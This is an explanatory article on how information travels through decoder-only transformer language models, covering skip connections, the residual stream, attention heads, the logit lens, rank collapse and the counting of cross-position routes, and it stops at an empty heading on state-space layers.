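# Copy and transfer in transformer language models: skip connections and attention heads as routes for information

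## How a transformer language model is built, and where information can travel

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The architecture dates from 2017, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Information travels through the model by two routes. Skip connections pass each word's internal state from one layer to the next, and attention heads bring parts of earlier words' states into the state of a later word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, trace these routes to explain why a model produced one output and not another.

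The original transformer had two halves, an encoder that read the sentence to be translated and a decoder that produced the translation. Many modern language models keep only the decoder, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Everything below concerns these decoder-only models.

### From text to logits

Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains attention using the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A tokenizer might cut this phrase into five tokens, "A", "scared", the comma, "winged" and "creature". Each token has a position, here from 1 to 5. The cuts can fall in odd places. In the models of Elhage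 and colleagues, whose vocabulary had about 50,000 entries, a name such as "Ralph" could be one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one.

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned during training. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Many models add information about the token's position here, while others bring it in later, when attention heads compare positions. Apart from any position information, the vector for "creature" is the same whatever words precede it.

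The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each containing a set of attention heads followed by a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. GPT-3 has 96 layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The model keeps a separate state for each position in every layer, so five vectors enter the stack and five come out.

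At the top, the unembedding multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the program that runs the model uses them to pick the next token. Only the scores at the last position matter for continuing the phrase, so the final vector at "creature" has to give a higher score to something like "fly" or "huddle" than to "debate". The chosen token is added to the text at position 6, and the model runs again.

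With no layers, the "creature" vector would go straight from embedding to unembedding, so the model could learn only which token tends to follow which. It could put "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues, but "scared" or "winged" could not affect what it predicts after "creature".

### A layer as two additions

Call the state at one position x as it enters a layer. The layer changes it in two steps:

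x′ = x + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here a₁ to a_H are the outputs of the layer's H attention heads at this position, and MLP(x′) is the output of the MLP. These vectors all have the same length as x. The next layer takes x″ as its input x.

The skip connections are the plain x in the first line and the plain x′ in the second. Each one adds a component's input, unchanged, to that component's output. Many authors call them residual connections. One practical reason for having them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that each component only has to supply an update instead of rebuilding all the useful information from scratch.

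Writing out the two lines for every layer shows that the state at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the heads and MLPs below have added at that position. This running sum is the residual stream. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the current sum by a learned matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to the sum. The addition itself does not remove x, although a later component can write a vector that cancels part of it.

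The two equations leave out normalisation, which rescales a state to a standard size before a head or an MLP uses it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that Llama 2 and other recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Early transformers normalised the output of each block. Modern ones normalise the state before each component reads it, so the rescaling affects only the copy the component uses and leaves the x in the running sum unchanged. Barez and colleagues also leave normalisation out of their equations, on the ground that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. The omission is an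 approximation because the scale factor changes from one input to the next.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix expands the state, typically to four times its width. A nonlinear function then passes some of the resulting numbers and suppresses others, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. If heads have brought information about "Golden Gate" into the state of "bridge", the MLP can combine the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge and add facts stored in its weights during training, such as the bridge's city. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, stresses that MLPs do not move information between positions but operate on what the heads below have moved in. He also puts their share of the computation in OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, at 80%, so a description of the two routes leaves out most of the model's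 arithmetic.

### What an attention head does

A head multiplies states from the stream by learned weights to get three kinds of lists of numbers, called queries, keys and values. It forms a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position available to it, including the current one. How well the query matches a key determines how much weight the head gives to the value at that key's position. Introductions often loosely describe the query as what a token needs, the key as what a token offers and the value as the information itself.

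The head scores each match by multiplying query and key entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

The head takes an average of the values, weighted by the attention pattern, and projects it back to the width of the stream. The result is the head's output, one of the a-terms in the first equation. A value often has only 64 or 128 entries, while the stream has hundreds or thousands, so a head picks up only a small part of a state.

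In the example, a head might form a query at "creature" that matches the keys of adjectives. If "scared" and "winged" each get a weight of 0.45 and the other three positions share the remaining 0.1, the output is mostly a blend of the values at "scared" and "winged". Adding it to the stream at "creature" makes verbs of flight or fear more likely. Beckmann and Queloz give this head as a hypothetical example. What a real head responds to is often much harder to describe.

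Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many interpretability experiments, has 12 heads per layer, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Qwen3-8B has 32 heads per layer, or 1,152 in all, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

A head at "winged" cannot draw on the later word "creature", because decoder-only models apply a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. They use the mask because they produce text one token at a time, and *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) states that a new token should not affect the earlier parts of the text.

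### The grid

The model can be pictured as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top, so that each token has its own column. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) draws it this way, with the residual stream flowing vertically and one "attention stream" per head flowing horizontally. Skip connections carry information up a single column, while attention heads carry it between columns. The MLP and normalisation each work within one column.

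Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information from one position to another, and circuit analyses depend on this fact. The exception is in some recent hybrid models, which replace some of their attention layers with state-space layers that also move information across positions (*Sightline*, 2026). Other models restrict some attention layers to a window of nearby positions. Those layers can't move information directly between distant positions, but the restriction adds no new kind of route.

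*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) contrasts transformers with older recurrent networks, which had no direct horizontal route of this sort. To get information from the first word of a sentence to the tenth, a recurrent network had to keep it in its state at every word in between, whereas a transformer can move it in one step at any layer.

A head is also limited by its depth, since it can read only the states that positions have on entering its layer. Suppose that the MLP in layer 10 is the first component to compute something useful at "winged". Heads from layer 11 upward can move the result to "creature", but heads in the first ten layers cannot. Beckmann and Queloz note that a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier column also computes, but at a higher layer. Within a single run of the model, information travels up and to the right, never down or to the left. It returns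 from the top of the grid to the bottom only when the model produces a token and that token starts a new column.

Even so, information can take many routes. In a model with two layers, information about "scared" can reach the top of the "creature" column in four ways. It can cross in layer 1 and then go straight up, go straight up and then cross in layer 2, or cross partway in layer 1, to the comma or to "winged", and the rest of the way in layer 2. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, there are 8,436 such routes, without counting differences in which head made each crossing or what the MLPs did along the way. The architecture determines which routes are possible, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones a trained model uses on a given text.

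### Circuits, and two ways of testing them

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. These connections run through the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a head in layer 2 can connect directly to one in layer 30, because every component's output stays in a sum that all later layers read.

Ablation and activation patching both change part of a model's computation to see what else changes. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with an average. Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from a run on another input.

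He and colleagues ran experiments similar to each of these. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Q: einstein is my friend. who is my friend. A:" and checked whether the model still produced the name after each intervention. In one set of experiments, they set chosen attention weights on the name to zero and left the other weights unchanged, which cuts individual connections without removing whole heads. In another, they let the model access the name only within a window of layers, took the resulting state at the last position, and inserted it into a run on the same prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. If the model still produced the name, the information must have arrived within that window.

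### What "copy" means

Some writers on transformers use "copy" for what both skip connections and attention heads do. Beckmann and Queloz write that the skip connection carries a copy of the incoming state around each block, and in the same paper they write that attention heads copy values from one token's stream into another's. Arora describes attention as picking out features to "copy over". Others say that skip connections copy information, while attention heads transfer or move it.

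Circuit researchers use the word more narrowly, for what certain heads do to the output. Elhage and colleagues say a head copies when its attention to a token raises the probability of that same token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones, though they found the exact boundary hard to draw. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests whether a head copies by replacing the name it picks up at its source position with a different name. If the head's contribution then favours the substitute, the head was carrying the name and counts as a copying head. If the contribution still favours whichever name the text repeats, the head was only tracking repetition. He and colleagues use "entity copying" to mean that the model as a whole repeats a name from the prompt in its answer, whatever components are responsible.

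From here on, we use *carry forward* for what skip connections do with information and *transfer* for what attention heads do with it. *Copying* is a transfer that makes the attended token, or the same content, more likely in the output. The head that brings "winged" into the state of "creature", and so makes "fly" more likely, transfers information without copying. If it made the model more likely to output "winged" again, it would be copying.

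## Skip connections: what is carried forward through the layers

A skip connection adds a component's input x to its output as an identity term, with no learned weight applied to it. A vector that layer 2 adds at some position is therefore still part of the sum at that position in layer 30. A later component can cancel it only by adding its negative.

Engineers first used skip connections to make deep networks trainable. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to LSTMs and highway networks, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to the later residual networks (ResNets). In a highway network, learned gates set how much of the input passes through unchanged. ResNets have no gates and always add the whole input. They still apply nonlinear functions to the running sum, whereas a transformer only adds to it.

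Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, show the benefit for training with three layers that do nothing except multiply by a matrix. Without skip connections the output is W₃W₂W₁x₀. If each matrix halves the length of its input, an eighth of the original length remains after three layers, and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of it after 36. The gradients, which training uses to adjust the early layers, shrink in the same way. With skip connections the output is

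x₃ = x₀ + W₁x₀ + W₂x₀ + W₃x₀ + W₂W₁x₀ + W₃W₁x₀ + W₃W₂x₀ + W₃W₂W₁x₀

The last term still shrinks, but x₀ arrives at full size whatever the matrices contain.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used the same sum to interpret trained models, treating the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computation itself.

### The direct path

Let t be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the current token and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the starting state W_E t, and the heads and MLPs then add vectors w₁ to w_n at that position. The unembedding matrix W_U acts on each part of the sum separately, so, leaving normalisation aside,

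logits = W_U W_E t + W_U w₁ + … + W_U w_n

The first term is the direct path, on which the embedding goes straight to the output. W_U W_E is a table with a column for each possible current token and a row for each possible next token. Earlier tokens do not affect the entries, so the direct path, like a model with no layers, can express only which token tends to follow which. Adding MLPs without attention heads would not remove this limit.

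Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers does best when W_U W_E approximates the logarithms of these pair frequencies. The match can't be exact in a model like GPT-2 small, which has about 50,000 tokens, and therefore 2.5 billion pairs, but a state of only 768 numbers. In a model with layers, other paths predict some of the same pairs, and the direct path seems to fill in those that general rules of grammar don't cover. Despite its name, the unembedding isn't the inverse of the embedding. If it were, the direct path would predict the current token again.

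### Virtual weights, bandwidth and erasure

Suppose a head in layer 2 writes the vector W_O r, and an MLP in layer 30 multiplies the stream by its input matrix W_I. The head's share of what the MLP receives is W_I W_O r. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O virtual weights, because it acts like a direct connection between the two components. If the product is zero, the MLP gets nothing directly from the head, however large the head's output. Layers 3 to 29 do not appear in the formula, but they can cancel what the head wrote or change the scale at which the MLP receives it.

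In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for direct links of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed, without letting the change spread further. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers showed strong effects, and the layers in a pair were not necessarily close together.

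Each head writes to only a small part of the stream, so two heads can use separate subspaces without interfering with each other's output. But the stream has too few dimensions for every component to have its own subspace. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, while its 144 heads have 64 each, or 9,216 in all, and its MLPs add another 36,864 neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Components therefore have to share overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and a component that reads one piece of information also picks up a little of others.

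Some components appear to clear space, perhaps because of this shortage. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so the neuron responds to a vector by writing its negative. They also found heads that attend mainly to their own position and write back a negative version of part of what they read there. They present both findings as hints of deletion, since the weights show that a component could delete something, but it may do so only in certain contexts.

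Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure in whole layers by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer is writing something new, a negative cosine suggests that it is erasing what is there, and a positive cosine suggests that it is strengthening what is there. On ten maths problems, the cosine in Llama 3.1 70B started near zero, turned positive for a few layers, and then stayed mostly negative until the middle of the stack, where it switched abruptly to positive. The measure is coarse, because a layer that erases one thing and adds another shows up only as erasing, and the cosine does not identify what was erased.

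### Present, readable, used

A stream with four entries shows how information can stay in the sum and still lose its effect. The embedding is (1,0,0,0), layer 1 adds (0,2,0,0), and layer 2 adds (-1,0,0,3). RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries.

| Stage | Stream | Root mean square | Second entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
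| Embedding | (1,0,0,0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1,2,0,0) | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| After layer 2 | (0,2,0,3) | 1.80 | 1.11 |

Layer 2 erases the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, but a component that reads the second entry after layer 2 gets 1.11 instead of the 1.79 it would have got one layer earlier. This dilution happens because layer 2 made the whole state larger and normalisation then scaled every entry down.

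"Still in the stream" can mean that information is present, that it is readable, or that the model uses it. Presence is the weakest of these claims and needs no experiment, because the architecture keeps every vector that a layer adds as a term in the sum. The embedding (1,0,0,0) is also still a term, even though the sum's first entry is now zero.

Information is readable if something can recover it from the current state. The 2 in the second entry is readable because any component with a weight on that entry will pick it up. The original 1 can't be read from its entry, which would look the same if it had started at 0 and layer 2 had subtracted nothing. The only possible trace of the 1 is the 3 in the last entry, if layer 2 writes that 3 only when it also cancels a 1.

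The model uses the information only if a later component responds to it in a way that affects the output. Suppose the only neuron that reads the second entry fires when the normalised value is above 1.5. It would fire after layer 1 but not after layer 2, even though a researcher could recover the 2 perfectly at both points. Testing whether the model uses the entry requires an intervention, such as setting the entry to zero, but interventions have side effects. Removing the 2 lowers the root mean square from 1.80 to 1.50, which raises the normalised fourth entry from 1.66 to 2.00. If the output then changes, the change in the fourth entry may be the cause.

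Real models also keep information that a task does not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They could recover image details irrelevant to the question from both the residual stream and the logits. In some cases, they could recover as much from the few highest logits as from direct projections of the full residual stream.

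### The logit lens

The most popular test of readability is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate state. Repeating this at every layer gives a ranking of next tokens for each one. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B these rankings begin to approach the model's final prediction around the middle of the stack, at about the depth where the cosines turn positive.

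The lens tests only whether the unembedding can extract the answer from a state. If the unembedding in the four-entry example had weights only on the last entry, the lens would miss the 2. Such failures are common in the middle layers. The stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so middle layers can store information in directions that the unembedding does not pick up. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens has a systematic bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

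The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned linear map and offset for each layer, fitted to bring the decoded predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that decoding accuracy in the middle layers rose from 0.05–0.08 with the raw lens to 0.30–0.36 with a learned one. Barez and colleagues point out that the tuned lens is designed to find what the model is likely to predict, which may differ from what the layer is computing, and that decodable information need not play any causal role.

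A model can also use information that neither lens finds. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers compute from a model's states on examples of a task. Adding a function vector to the stream makes the model carry out that task. When the task was naming a country's capital, a function vector steered a Llama model to the right answer with 0.88 accuracy. Both lenses scored 0.056, even when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted. A lens's failure to find relevant information in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer contains none.

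### What happens without skip connections

Attention averages states across positions, and repeated averaging makes things alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out how fast this happens in a network that consists of attention alone, with no skip connections and no MLPs. Put the states at all positions into a matrix X, one row per position, and let res(X) be what remains after subtracting from every row the single vector that best fits them all. For L layers with one head each, they prove that

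‖res(output)‖ ≤ (4β/√d)^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L)

where β limits the size of the weights and d is the length of the queries and keys. If the bracket equals 1 and the remainder starts at 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. The decline speeds up because similar states produce similar attention patterns, and similar patterns give every position nearly the same average. In the limit all rows are identical and the matrix has rank one, hence the name rank collapse.

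Skip connections add paths that pass through fewer heads. In a network with L layers of H heads, C(L, l) · H^l paths pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. The one path with l = 0 bypasses every head and preserves the differences between input tokens. Dong and colleagues used this path to show that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse. This doesn't guarantee that trained models avoid it, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem. They also found that MLPs can slow the collapse.

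Later work corrected parts of this account. The original proof requires every position to attend to every other, which a causal mask forbids. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that pure attention still collapses exponentially under a causal mask, though restricting heads to nearby positions slows the collapse. They also rejected the earlier claim that layer normalisation plays no role, showing that it can keep the states apart with suitable value matrices, though with some others the states still collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) disputes this with a theorem that normalisation does not prevent collapse. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions. Rescaling each row cannot change a matrix's rank in any single layer, whereas Wu and colleagues study where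 the states end up after many layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) calls the term "rank collapse" misleading, because a matrix can keep its full rank while its rows become almost identical.

Most of this theory describes untrained or simplified networks. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) produced a collapse in small language models during training. They multiplied the skip term by a factor α, kept it at 1 for 1,500 steps, and then gradually lowered it to 0.02. The models had not collapsed at α = 0.1, but did so between 0.03 and 0.02. Their loss rose to between 7.55 and 7.63 nats, close to the 7.64 nats of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. The collapsed models therefore made almost no use even of the current token, which the direct path alone would have supplied.

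Further training did not repair the damage. When all positions look alike, it makes no difference where a head attends, so almost no gradient reached the query and key weights. Gradually raising α back to 1 restored the differences between positions in all 18 networks, but only once α was at least 12 times its value at the collapse. In all the runs where restoring the skip connection brought the differences back, the loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network. Hofmann and Mäder note that lost training time may explain part of the gap. The models had only 9 to 11 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large ones.

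Transformers can be trained without skip connections, but it is harder. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites work in which such models needed about five times as many training steps. It also cites a finding that, in vision transformers, removing the skip connections around attention severely harms training, while removing those around MLPs does only modest harm. This fits the theory, since attention does the averaging. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), careful initialisation can make models without skip connections competitive, although very deep ones remain difficult to train. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) traces the instability to the softmax in attention and proposes a different attention matrix. The case for skip connections is therefore strong for the standard design, but it doesn't prove that every deep language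 model needs them.

### How the stream grows, and what late layers add

The stream keeps every update in one sum, so it grows longer as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L updates are independent and each has length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L. After 64 updates the stream is about 8 units long, so a new update of length 1 can change its direction only slightly. To overwrite the state, a layer would have to write a vector about 8 units long.

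Measurements confirm the growth but differ widely on its size. In *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm, or length, of the stream grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers analysed. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) write in *LayerRoPE* that the norm commonly grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. Single positions can also distort an average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report a 310-fold spike in the norm at the first position of Llama-3.1-8B.

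Late layers keep up with the growing stream to some extent by writing larger vectors. But most training runs penalise large weights, as Csordás and colleagues note. Figliolia and Millidge add that normalisation removes the stream's size from each layer's input, so a layer can match it only on average across tokens. They work at Zyphra, which proposes its own architecture as a remedy, but their argument doesn't depend on it. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's output relative to the stream stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that in a much smaller model, Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the state by nearly a right angle and most middle layers turned it much less.

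A small update can still affect the model's prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the computation in later layers changed little, but the prediction changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. Predictions for later tokens changed far less. Late layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction more than they prepare information for other positions or layers.

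Most of the apparent redundancy between layers comes from adding their updates together, so similarity between layers also does not show that depth is wasted. Gahtan and colleagues compute an "effective depth", which is 1 if the states at all layers are perfectly similar and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. Models with 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. But even if every layer's update were unrelated to the others, adding them up would give an effective depth of only 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below this reference value, mainly because the updates of different layers resemble one another.

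Researchers disagree on whether the growth is a defect. Layers read a normalised state, so its direction affects them far more than its size, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. *SiameseNorm* (2026) nevertheless treats growth as a limit on how much deep layers can contribute. Srivastava and Kanan take the opposite view. In 16 models, they found that the learned scale factors in the normalisation step also grow with depth, and they argue that these factors encode which layer is reading. Their own design lets the stream grow further while regulating what each layer reads and writes, and it outperformed the standard design at every model size they tested. Other teams change the sum. Some run several parallel streams, while the Kimi team's method learns how much weight to give each earlier layer's output, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at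 Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes.

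## Attention heads: what is moved between positions

An attention head adds a vector to the state that the skip connection passes on unchanged, and it computes this vector mostly from the states at other positions.

Elhage and colleagues write the computation in three steps. Let x_j be the state at position j, and A_ij the weight that the head gives to position j when it works at position i. The head multiplies each state by a matrix W_V to get a value, v_j = W_V x_j. It mixes the values according to the attention pattern, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. It then multiplies the mixture by W_O. Together, these steps give the head's output at position i:

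h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention pattern A has one number for each pair of positions, and each number scales all entries of a state equally. The matrix W_O W_V transforms the entries of a state in the same way at every position. The head can therefore mix the states before or after transforming them and get the same result. Elhage and colleagues write the combined operation as a tensor product, A ⊗ W_O W_V.

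Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the mixtures from all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's mixture by its block, and adding the results gives the same output, so researchers can study each head separately.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

The attention pattern comes from two other matrices. Before softmax, the score that a head at position i gives to position j is

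s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d

where d is the length of the queries and keys. Researchers call the product W_Qᵀ W_K the QK circuit and the product W_O W_V the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head reads. The OV circuit determines what it moves from there and in which directions it writes the result. The two circuits share no weights, so two heads can have the same pattern and move different things. Once the weight on a position is set, what the head moves from it depends only on the state at that position and not on the query. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This makes the scores sensitive to distance but leaves the OV circuit alone.

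Take a stream with three entries and a head that reads entry 1 and writes to entry 3.

| Position | State | Weight | Weight × entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,5,0) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (1,1,0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 (destination) | (0,4,0) | 0.1 | 0 |

The head moves 1.6 to the destination. The skip connection carries (0,4,0) forward, so the sum there is (0,4,1.6). Position 1 has most of the attention weight, but the head does not move its 5 because the OV circuit does not read entry 2. Position 1 also keeps its 2, because a transfer adds to the destination without changing the source.

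If the pattern is held fixed and normalisation is ignored, the head is linear in the streams it reads. Doubling all three states doubles its output to 3.2, and the contributions of the three positions add up. In a real run, the pattern depends on the same states. Suppose that the keys read entry 2, and that replacing the 5 with a 0 cuts position 1's share from 0.7 to 0.1 before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The weights become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the head now moves 1.0 to position 3 instead of 1.6, even though the 5 itself was never moved.

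*Sightline* gives an exact formula that separates these two influences. A small change in the normalised state at position s changes the head's output at a later position t at the rate

A_ts W_O [W_V + (v_s − r_t) q_tᵀ W_K / √d]

where q_t is the query at t. The W_V term is the change in what the head moves. The other term is the change in how much attention position s receives, which matters only if the value there differs from the mixture the head already has. In the example that difference is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so raising position 1's score by 0.1 moves about 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028 more. Both terms contain the weight A_ts, so a head that gives a position no weight cannot pass on a small change there. A large change is different, because it can raise the weight itself. *Sightline* constructs a head that gives a position a weight of only 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and still produces a different output when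 the content of that position changes.

Researchers who trace information through a model often freeze the attention patterns, which keeps the W_V term and drops the other term. Earlier work at Anthropic did this, and *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains what it missed. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 listed as option B, and it answered "B". With the patterns frozen, the analysis showed a link from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, but not why the heads had read from that option rather than from A or C.

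Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores in terms of features, meaning directions that stand for recognisable content. Each score multiplies one position's state by another's, so if both states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In a multiple-choice example, the heads that fetched the answer "B" responded to features marking a correct answer, and experiments that strengthened or weakened those features at different options supported this account. The method explains the scores but not the whole attention pattern, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may therefore attend to one position partly because something lowered the other scores, and the researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

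### Part of a state, never the whole

The head in the example moves one number out of three. Real heads have the same kind of limit. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each head's values have 128 (*Mistral 7B*, 2023). Each head's W_O W_V matrix has almost 17 million entries, but its rank is at most 128. A state can therefore change in at least 3,968 independent directions without affecting what the head moves from it.

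Adding more heads does not always lift the limit. Mistral 7B has 32 heads per layer, but they share 8 sets of keys and values, so a whole layer can read at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 dimensions of any one state. In GPT-2 small, 12 heads with 64 dimensions each add up to the full 768. The blog post *There are two distinct information highways in the transformer architecture* argues that values could in principle make nearly everything in an earlier state available to later positions. Unlike a single layer of Mistral 7B, a single layer of GPT-2 small can do this if its heads read different directions and all attend to the same position.

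A low-rank transfer can still carry a lot of information. Sixteen yes-or-no values can distinguish 65,536 tokens, which is more than GPT-2's vocabulary, so 128 numbers are more than enough to identify one token. Arora gives the example of a head in GPT-2 small that attends to the previous token and so adds to each state some information about which token came before.

### Which routes are possible

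An attention head can read earlier positions only at its own depth, even though during generation the model has already run those positions through all its layers. In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist explains that this restriction allows parallel training. The hardware can compute layer 1 for every position of a training text at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at position 5 needed the final-layer output at position 4, the hardware would have to process the positions one after another, as in a recurrent network. The drawback is a trade-off between early and late transfers. A later head receives better results, because more computation has gone into them, but fewer layers remain to use them.

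Within these limits, one can count the routes from one position to another k places to the right through L attention layers. In each layer, information either stays in its column or moves right by some number of positions. A route is therefore a list of L whole numbers, none of them negative, that add up to k. To count the lists, draw k dots in a row and put L − 1 bars among them, so that the dots before the first bar are the steps taken in layer 1, the dots up to the next bar are those taken in layer 2, and so on. The row has L + k − 1 symbols, and choosing which k of them are dots fixes the route, so the number of routes is

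C(L + k − 1, k)

For two layers and a distance of two positions, the number of routes is C(3, 2) = 3. The information can move two places in layer 1, two places in layer 2, or one place in each. A proof in *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) builds up the same numbers layer by layer. For a fixed number of layers L, the number of routes grows as k to the power L − 1, where k is the distance in positions. Across 1,000 positions in a model with 36 layers, there are about 10⁶⁵ routes.

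The formula doesn't distinguish between heads. If each layer has 12 heads and we count them separately, the three routes become 12 + 12 + 144 = 168. Kamath and colleagues found that the number of routes grew too large to trace, so they described the stream in terms of a new set of features at every layer. Each link they examine therefore passes through at most one head.

Most of these routes carry very little. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* derives an upper limit on how strongly a small change at one position can affect another. The limit is a sum over routes, each counted in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. For a route with five crossings at weight 0.1, that product is 0.00001. In *Sightline*'s tests on Qwen3-8B, the direct route, which crosses once from a piece of the prompt to the positions producing the output, accounted for a median of 71% of the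 effect of removing that piece.

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the attention weights at a position control only what is read directly from earlier tokens. Even if the heads at "creature" give "scared" no weight, they can still pick up some information about "scared" indirectly, from the states at the comma and at "winged". An attention pattern that looks right may therefore bring in irrelevant information that other positions picked up earlier.

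In models that restrict attention to a window, information from outside the window can reach a position only through intermediate positions. Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens and 32 layers, so information can in theory travel about 131,000 tokens by moving once per layer. Information from 10,000 tokens back needs at least three moves, and each passes on only a low-rank part of a mixture of the attended positions.

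### The written token as a route

A result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers of later positions only through the token that the model writes. If layer 30 is the first to compute that a sum is 42, writing "42" makes that result available from layer 1 upward at the next position.

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey at most about 15.6 bits, whereas the state that produced it has thousands of entries. Any information in that state that did not affect the choice of token remains available only to attention heads at the same depth or above.

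Writing a token also gives the model more steps. Arora notes that a model with 12 layers can make only 12 transfers of information in sequence, even if it has 144 heads, because heads in the same layer work in parallel. He suggests that this makes adding large numbers hard, since a long sum may need more carries than the model has layers. A model that writes down an intermediate result can start again from layer 1 with that result as its input.

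### State-space layers

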